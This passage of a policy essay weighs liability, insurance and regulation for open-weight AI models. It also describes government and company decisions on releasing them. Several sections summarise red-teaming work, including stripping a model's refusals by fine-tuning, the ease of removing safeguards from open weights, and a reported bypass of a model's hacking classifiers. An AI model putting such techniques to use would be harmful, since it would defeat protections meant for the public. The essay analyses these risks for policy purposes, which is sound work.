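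By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. The filings do not show how many customers have lost cover, and a lawyer told Jergler in July that this might stay unclear until policies came up for renewal. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warns of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad.

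Insurers have good reasons to be careful. They normally rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, but Lyons points out that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and there is little history to base prices on. Open weights make the problem worse because every copy has the same flaws and the developer cannot fix every copy.

The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI or build it into products. An ordinary policy would never have paid for Larch's $100 billion catastrophe, but insurers unwilling to cover ordinary losses are unlikely to offer $30 billion of cover for an extreme one. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no replacement for the lost cover among "admitted" products (those from state-licensed insurers). Under Weil's proposal, a developer that cannot find insurance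 may not deploy its model unless it has enough capital to cover the risk itself. Until a market develops, compulsory insurance could amount to a ban for all but the richest companies. Such a market may develop. Lyons recalls that insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies about 20 years ago and then sold a great deal of separate cyber insurance.

### Objections from open-source developers and small firms

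Weil argues that strict liability slows development only when the risks begin to rival the benefits, because otherwise developers and their customers would be willing to pay the extra cost. This is reasonable for a company that sells access to its model, but not for a developer that gives its weights away. Suppose a release is worth $500 million to researchers and small businesses but only $20 million to the developer, and the expected harm is $100 million. The total benefits exceed the expected harm, yet the developer would not release the weights if it had to bear the full $100 million.

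Weil responds that governments should reward useful work directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. This would solve the problem in theory, but a legislature could easily adopt the liability and never fund the rewards, so open-source developers have a good argument.

Small firms object that only large companies could afford the insurance. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing project Drupal, similarly warns that regulations only the largest laboratories can meet may protect them from competition without making anyone safer. Weil would scale the insurance to a model's dangerous capabilities, so a firm that publishes a small translation model should need little or none. The objection is much weaker for a small firm with a dangerous model. The firm's lack of money does not make the model safer, and bankruptcy limits its incentive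 to prevent harm more than it limits a large company's.

Strict liability may also push releases abroad. A foreign developer with no assets to seize in the victim's country can ignore a judgment. Weil would like a treaty under which the United States and China enforce each other's judgments, but he doubts it is feasible.

### The European exclusion for open-source software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which sets the EU's strict rules for defective products, exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a model as a hobby should therefore be exempt, and a non-profit normally should be too.

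Releasing a model for free is not enough to qualify for the exemption. Under the directive's preamble, software is commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Products that a company gives away in a sponsorship campaign also count as commercial. By that reasoning, a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is probably engaged in a commercial activity. Many open-weight models may also not count as open-source software, which the preamble describes as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

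A company that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software, and the volunteer who wrote it is not. If the software was commercial, the victim can recover the whole loss from either the company or the software's developer. A small software firm can ask the company using its work to waive any later claim against it, but neither can limit by contract what it owes the victim.

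Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Where safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the danger and the original manufacturer did not foresee the change in its risk assessment. So if Larch predicted there that people would remove the safeguards, removing them may not count as a substantial modification.

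Larch could still argue that the model was not defective when it published the weights. A victim would reply that the flimsy safeguards were the defect. The directive supports the victim on one point, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The directive's example is someone exploiting a security flaw.

People harmed by exempt software can still sue under national law if they can prove fault. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law to replace the proposal the Commission had withdrawn (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member wanted the new law to cover the testing and development of AI, which could include a developer's decisions before release. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough.

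### Does responsibility follow control?

Buytaert argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Suppose someone fine-tunes Larch's model for medical work and posts the new version on a hosting site. A software company builds it into an app for clinics and lets the app change prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The app doubles a dose and a patient dies.

The software company is the most responsible, because it gave the model the power to change prescriptions and could have required a doctor to approve each change. The fine-tuner altered the model and described what he had changed, so he should share the blame if he made it less reliable or falsely said that he had tested it. He and the software company could agree on who pays, since, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out, contracts can shift the risk of liability between developers. The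 hosting site cannot test every model it carries, but it can check files for malicious code, show where a model came from and act on a credible warning, and it should not have to pay if it did these things.

Larch should probably owe nothing for the clinic's use of its model if it described the model's limits honestly, because it had no say in that use. In the hospital attack, however, Larch's last chance to prevent the harm was before it published the weights, when it had complete control. The principle works only if this earlier control counts, because otherwise a developer could escape responsibility by giving its model away. Buytaert does count it and holds developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release.

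The principle is less helpful in deciding whether the victim or a less responsible company should bear the financial loss when the person most responsible is anonymous or bankrupt. Buytaert mentions that many American states hold bars liable for serving visibly drunk customers who later hurt someone. A bartender can see the customer, and a company that offers hosted access can often see worrying messages, but Larch knows nothing about the people who download its weights.

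Lawsuits cannot address every harm that a release contributes to. Weil describes a case in which a developer's published weights help rival laboratories catch up, and a company at the frontier responds by rushing out a careless product. People hurt by that product could not realistically sue the developer that published the weights, even though publishing them made the accident more likely. Weil, who otherwise prefers lawsuits to regulation, thinks this may justify regulating open releases directly.

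## Whether open release of capable models should be restricted

Since lawsuits cannot deal with every harm that published weights make possible, a government might stop some developers from publishing them at all. The argument for doing this to a particular model has six premises:

1. The model has a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon.
2. Publishing the weights would give that capability to people who lacked it.
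3. Nobody can rely on the model's safeguards after publication.
4. Nobody can undo the publication.
5. The added harm would outweigh the benefits of publishing.
6. A restriction would work even though developers in other countries publish similar models.

Someone who agrees that a model is dangerous might still oppose restricting its open release because an equally capable model is already public. The case for restriction also depends on the type of danger, since the same model could greatly increase the risk of hacking without increasing the risk of biological weapons.

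### What an attacker could make of a model

A developer can find out whether its model refuses dangerous requests by testing the version it plans to publish. But an attacker will alter the model first, so the developer also needs to test what altered versions could do. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which appeared in a journal in March 2026, only one developer of a frontier open-weight model had reported testing altered versions before release. That developer was OpenAI, which published gpt-oss in August 2025.

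*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its own model as dangerous as possible. The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They removed nearly all of the model's refusals without reducing its general abilities, then trained it further in biology and hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High," the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

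In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the altered model and o3 performed about equally on average.

The hacking results were less worrying. After training on 264 practice challenges, the model improved slightly on professional-level ones, but chance could explain the difference. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching downloaded software for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b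 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

The study is good evidence about gpt-oss because it tested what a capable attacker could produce. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real task. Answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than making a pathogen in a laboratory, and the hacking exercises included no undiscovered flaws in real software.

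The result is weak evidence about newer models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and gpt-oss scores about 141. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scores about 152. That gap of about 11 points is larger than the gap of about eight between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. The first premise therefore needs a new test for each model, and most developers have not reported one.

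### Marginal risk

A dangerous capability is a reason to withhold a model only if withholding it makes a difference. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
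2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" finds that open image generators pose a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images, meaning a risk beyond that of existing technology. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But someone can adapt an open image generator to a particular victim, after which people with no skill can use it. Many of these generators run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Acting against the adapted models and the images themselves is more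 feasible.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that open models posed a low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the models too, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. The paper also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had omitted or only partly completed some steps of its framework for assessing risk. It noted that this did not make the studies wrong, but meant that they did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk.

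The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try 1,000 times a year to break into hospitals' computers. Ordinary hacking tools succeed in 2% of attempts, and the best model already public raises this to 5%. An imaginary developer, Larch AI, has a new model that would raise it to 6%. However, hospitals could also use Larch's model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, which would halve the success rate of every kind of attack.

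| Comparison | Break-ins if Larch does not publish | Break-ins if it does | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a world that has no AI models | 20 | 60 | 40 more |
| With the models already public | 50 | 60 | 10 more |
| The same, if hospitals can make repairs only after publication | 50 | 30 | 20 fewer |
| With hosted access for hospitals, who make the same repairs | 25 | 30 | 5 more |

Larch's release should be compared with the alternatives that exist now, rather than with a world without AI, which would make it look reckless. If hospitals have no other way to get the model, publishing it prevents 20 break-ins a year. If Larch could have given hospitals hosted access and refused the criminals, who would then have kept using the older public model, publishing it causes five break-ins a year. People who agree about what the model does can therefore disagree about whether publishing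 it is dangerous.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The altered gpt-oss usually scored highest, but OpenAI had not given the other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

Comparing each release only with models that are already public has a serious flaw. If five developers in turn publish models that each add ten break-ins a year, each can truthfully say that its model added little, but together they have added 50 a year. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well, which seems right. A small marginal risk is a good defence for one developer, but a government has to consider the combined risk of all the releases.

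### Who gains the capability

How much a release adds also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. On Epoch AI's general score, the best open models have trailed by about four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that this gap was slightly wider than in October 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that closed models had matched the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days earlier and that of Amazon's Ergo 177 days earlier.

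The gap seems wider in hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier. In October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open model on that measure.

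These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score then overstates its ability.

Most people could have used a similar capability through a company's servers several months before it appeared in an open model. Open release mainly helps people who could not afford the company's prices or whom the company would have refused or banned, including some criminals.

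In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that cyberattacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using software designed for testing an organisation's defences, which lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the centre's explanation that attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers offer unauthorised access to closed models.

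This updates the 2024 finding that nobody knew of criminals succeeding with open models. But the centre did not say what share of the attacks used open models, and some attackers would presumably have gone to the resellers instead. It also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the programs gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. The programs changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks. For hacking, then, the second premise is true mainly in that open models make existing crimes cheaper.

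The centre said that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were easy to detect because they were so noisy. AI also helps with repairs. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. However, one of his senior colleagues expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. A repair protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it, and many are slow to do so.

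### Safeguards and recall

People often remove the safeguards from open-weight models. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that thousands of models without their safeguards are available on Hugging Face. Researchers have tried to train models whose refusals survive tampering. Developers of these methods often report that a model withstood hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems* reports that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights and usually uses several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable.) The more durable methods usually made the model worse at other tasks.

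A more promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (small pieces of text), more than ten times as long as earlier methods had lasted. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities and used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

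The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, so an attacker could try to get around the filtering by connecting one to a search engine. A filtered model might search less well than an unfiltered one, as an amateur searches less well than an expert, but this is uncertain. Another limitation is that the models were small by current standards.

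OpenAI had less success with its own filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without the halving. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a model can still learn plenty from half the data. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that filtering works better when it removes a whole area of science than when it targets a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. Filtering may be of little use against hacking, because attacking a system takes largely the same knowledge as protecting it.

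A defence that survives thousands of training steps may still be inexpensive to defeat, since *Open Technical Problems* points out that training of this length can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable material may be harder, which is a good reason to protect specialised datasets on dangerous pathogens. On present evidence, the third premise is true for hacking and for most refusals, but careful filtering could make it partly false for biology.

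The fourth premise is true. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss, which users were downloading more than three million times a month by the time *Open Technical Problems* appeared. Because publication is permanent, publishing a model by mistake is worse than waiting unnecessarily, although permanence does not itself make a model dangerous.

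### The benefits of openness

Independent research is one of the main benefits of open release. Outsiders need the weights to study how a model works internally, and Kapoor and colleagues note that companies with closed models regularly retire old ones, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments on them. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusively, also needs a model without safety filters. DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the frontier. A researcher who wants to know where a bias came from needs the training data as well as the weights. A company could instead give selected researchers access to a closed model, but it would then be choosing who may criticise its product.

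Open models also protect privacy. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to anyone, and a bank can adapt a model to its customers' data without sharing that data. The Centre for Future Generations adds that European institutions could use open models to analyse cyberattacks without sending sensitive information through foreign companies. The benefit is smaller in practice because organisations without suitable computers or staff often rent an open model from a hosting company and send their data there.

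Open models are usually cheaper. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in September 2026 the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but the comparison uses published prices. Those prices exclude the cost of the engineers a company needs if it runs the model itself. Some of Mozilla's other examples involve people whom commercial developers had little reason to serve. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language.

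Competition from open models lowers prices even for people who use closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume that passed through OpenAI's API at the end of March. They describe a fear among investors that open models will turn AI into a commodity with thin profits, which would benefit customers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open models let small companies avoid the cost of training. They estimate that computing for Meta's Llama 2 series cost about $6 million, and the cost is far higher for current models. They also expect open models to do little to reduce concentration among chipmakers.

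The wider economic evidence is indirect. The Centre for Future Generations cites a European Commission study that found that companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and that this added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the economy. An open-weight model resembles open-source software in some respects, but few people can read or improve its weights the way programmers improve shared code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the same think tank, acknowledges that few studies examine the economic effects of open models themselves.

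Open release is dangerous because it is permanent, but that permanence also benefits governments, since no foreign company or state can switch off a model they have downloaded. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. A Swiss public consortium trained its own model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The Centre for Future Generations warns that European countries that rely on Chinese open models would replace one dependency with another. The warning is reasonable, though a country that already has a copy depends on China only for the next version. Europe would find it hard to replace those models quickly, since it has about 5% to 6% of the world's computing capacity for AI, compared with roughly 75% in the United States.

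The last benefit of open release is that it limits concentrated power. When a few companies run the models that people use to find information and write, they decide which topics those models can cover. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models let others set different rules. Open models also reduce the risk that thousands of products that depend on one model will fail in the same way. This benefit is hard to measure, and owners of large data centres would still have an advantage if every model were open. But it may be the most important benefit in the long run, because a government or company that misused its control over AI would be unlikely to correct itself.

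Nobody has measured these benefits and the risks in the same units, and Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh one against the other. The fifth premise is easier to judge by asking what people would lose if only the most capable models stayed closed. The cassava farmers and most clinics would lose very little. Safety researchers, smaller countries and people worried about concentrated power would lose more, because they need models close to the frontier. A narrow restriction is therefore much more likely to be worthwhile than a broad one, but it still has real drawbacks.

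### Models from other countries

A restriction in one country cannot stop developers elsewhere from releasing models openly. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, according to the Centre for Future Generations, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. Raschka's figures suggest that if the United States alone had banned open release, American researchers and companies would have lost a domestic alternative to Chinese models, with little effect on what criminals could do. Amazon could not have published Ergo, but attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was almost three months closer to the frontier.

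The sixth premise is more plausible when the country imposing the restriction has the leading model. If an American company published the weights of its best closed model, open models would catch up with the frontier in a day. Keeping those weights closed preserves a gap of perhaps three to seven months, or longer if the private benchmarks are accurate. That time is valuable if hospitals and software makers get early access and use it to repair flaws.

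An agreement between countries would achieve more than restrictions in one country. Chinese developers would also suffer from a biological attack, and Z.AI has already co-written a risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. But a company gives up much less by co-writing a framework than by not releasing a model. An agreement would need a way to check that every developer kept to it, and it would not remove models that are already public.

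Governments can reduce some risks without controlling model weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This would make it harder to turn a model's instructions into a pathogen, whichever country the model came from. The Centre for Future Generations also proposes restricting the specialised data needed to adapt a model for dangerous work. These measures are worthwhile even if a restriction on models succeeds, and they become more important if it fails.

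### Publishing by default, in tiers, after a delay or not at all

Mozilla comes closest to favouring publication by default. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises the Māori broadcaster, the African farmers and the Swiss consortium because none of them had to ask permission. Kapoor and colleagues do not adopt this position, but they supply the best argument for it, which is that a restriction gives up known benefits for an uncertain gain if critics cannot show that open models add to a risk. This is persuasive for a model clearly weaker than those already public, but less so at the frontier, where the developer knows far more about the model than its critics and nobody can gather evidence of misuse until after the release. Özcan and colleagues also warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

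Their own proposal is to release models in tiers. Models with limited capabilities would face few restrictions, while developers of more capable ones would need progressively stronger evidence that they had controlled the risks. Above a certain threshold, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as researchers must apply to use UK Biobank's medical data. Others might work with the model in a protected environment without receiving a copy. Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds and designing the tests.

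Özcan and colleagues support this with the history of gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety tests and decided by its own standards that the model was safe enough. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A common standard would have treated the three companies alike. But the proposal does not settle where to put the thresholds, which is the hardest question. In OpenAI's study, a model's ranking changed from test to test and some results were uncertain by several percentage points, so a model close to a threshold could pass or fail by chance. A model can also become more capable after release if someone connects it to better tools. Kapoor and colleagues note that limits on who may download a model are also hard to enforce. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online, although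 the company had offered them only to approved researchers.

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights instead of withholding them permanently, and it keeps the control that hosted access gives it until it publishes them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. *Open Technical Problems* recommends research on ways to release a model in stages, including systems that keep part of the model on the developer's servers. These systems are still slow and may be insecure.

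Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. Suppose that publishing Larch's model would bring benefits of $20 million a month, and that immediate publication carries a 5% chance of leading to an attack costing $5 billion. A six-month delay costs $120 million. If repairs made during those months would halve the chance of an attack, the delay saves $125 million on average, slightly more than it costs. If the repairs would prevent only a tenth of such attacks, the delay saves $25 million and is not worthwhile. Nor is it worthwhile if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the second week.

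The remaining position is that developers should not openly release models above a certain threshold. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear in the near future could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness. They recommended that developers not open such models, at least at first, and look for other ways to provide the same benefits, such as access for researchers and a wider say in how companies develop AI. This leaves room for a later release, so the paper is less absolute than its critics sometimes suggest. Seger later co-wrote, with many others, *Open Technical Problems*, which looks for safeguards that would make more open releases acceptable.

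These positions overlap, since a tiered system can allow the release of most models by default, delay some and withhold a few. It could also treat each danger differently. A delay is most useful against hacking, because it gives software makers time to repair flaws. It is much less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine against every possible pathogen in six months. A model that crosses OpenAI's High threshold in biology even after filtering should probably stay closed until defences improve. For fake sexual images, restricting new models would not affect the generators people already have, and officials can do more by acting against the sites that distribute versions adapted to depict real victims.

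## Who decides on release today

A threshold or delay has little effect unless someone has the power to apply it. At present, a company can decide whether to release a model, a government can press it to hold back even though no law requires the company to comply, or binding law can impose duties that a regulator or court enforces. These arrangements overlap in practice, since a company that fears an order may voluntarily do what the order would require.

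### What companies have chosen

Four decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic give an idea of the range.

| Decision | Stated reason | Who got access | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of fake news, impersonation and spam | Everyone for the smallest version, selected researchers for larger ones, and everyone after nine months | No regulator, but others could build a similar model |
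| Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Its hacking ability and the lack of good enough safeguards | Organisations that Anthropic chose | Nobody had a clear power to order a wider release |
| Anthropic's general release of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Stronger safeguards | The public | The US government, which did so within three days |
| Anthropic's pause on new frontier models, November 2026 | Filters against misuse need to improve | No general access to new frontier models | Anthropic, whenever it likes |

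OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. A few university groups studied the larger ones while OpenAI published them one by one. OpenAI released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But its control was limited, because two recent Brown University graduates had published their own imitation of the full model in August.

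The April 2026 decision concerned a far more capable model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited it to a consortium of technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it eventually wanted ordinary users to have models of this class, but first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Willison was not given access, but he found the risks credible and thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off for the extra time. However, the arrangement let one company decide who could repair their software first, and a hospital it left out could not appeal.

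Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 differs mainly in its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for requests and outputs related to hacking. When they block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Better safeguards are a good reason to change a decision, though outsiders cannot tell how much competition also affected the timing.

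Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's latest voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including the pause on general release. The pause keeps the public from using new models that Anthropic has finished, but it need not stop Anthropic from using them internally or sharing them with selected partners. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends).

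Neither step binds the company. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and shareholders who want more revenue may press it to end the pause early.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do. The order gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.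 Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

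Ten days after the signing, the government used a much stronger power. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

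Unlike the voluntary framework, the directive was legally binding. But export law contains no standard for when a hosted model is too dangerous to offer, and it is debatable whether it covers hosted access at all. A foreign user of Fable 5 receives answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that selling computing power over the internet was a service outside its export rules. Anthropic complied with the directive, and the dispute ended, apparently without a court ruling on whether export law covers hosted access.

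The government acted after it learnt of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could easily check it. If the result is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no new capability.

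The government may have feared that one bypass was a sign of others, and a hosted model is easy to switch back on. These are fair reasons for a short suspension, but they are less convincing for one of nearly three weeks, especially because the directive gave Anthropic no details of the security concern.

Amodei had argued two days earlier that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic maintained this view in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), asking for a "statutory process" that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can prevent every bypass.

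On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a much vaguer standard than a test a model can pass or fail.

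OpenAI had planned a general launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, in late June. Instead, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this. No public order required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### The July dispute over open models

In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Reports soon followed that officials might restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States.

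According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List a year earlier, which would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. However, the list formally restricts what Americans supply to a foreign company, so it is poorly suited to stopping them from downloading a model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has now threatened sanctions as well. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model, which means training Kimi K3 on that model's outputs.

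China was considering limits too. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing might restrict exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Restrictions by either government could have cut off American companies' access to new Chinese models.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. The signatories argued that open weights let organisations avoid dependence on one supplier and let defenders study the same capabilities that attackers use. They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers. They wanted the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules. The letter is more candid than most lobbying in accepting that open weights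 carry real risks. Many signatories also stood to gain, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and several others build products with such models.

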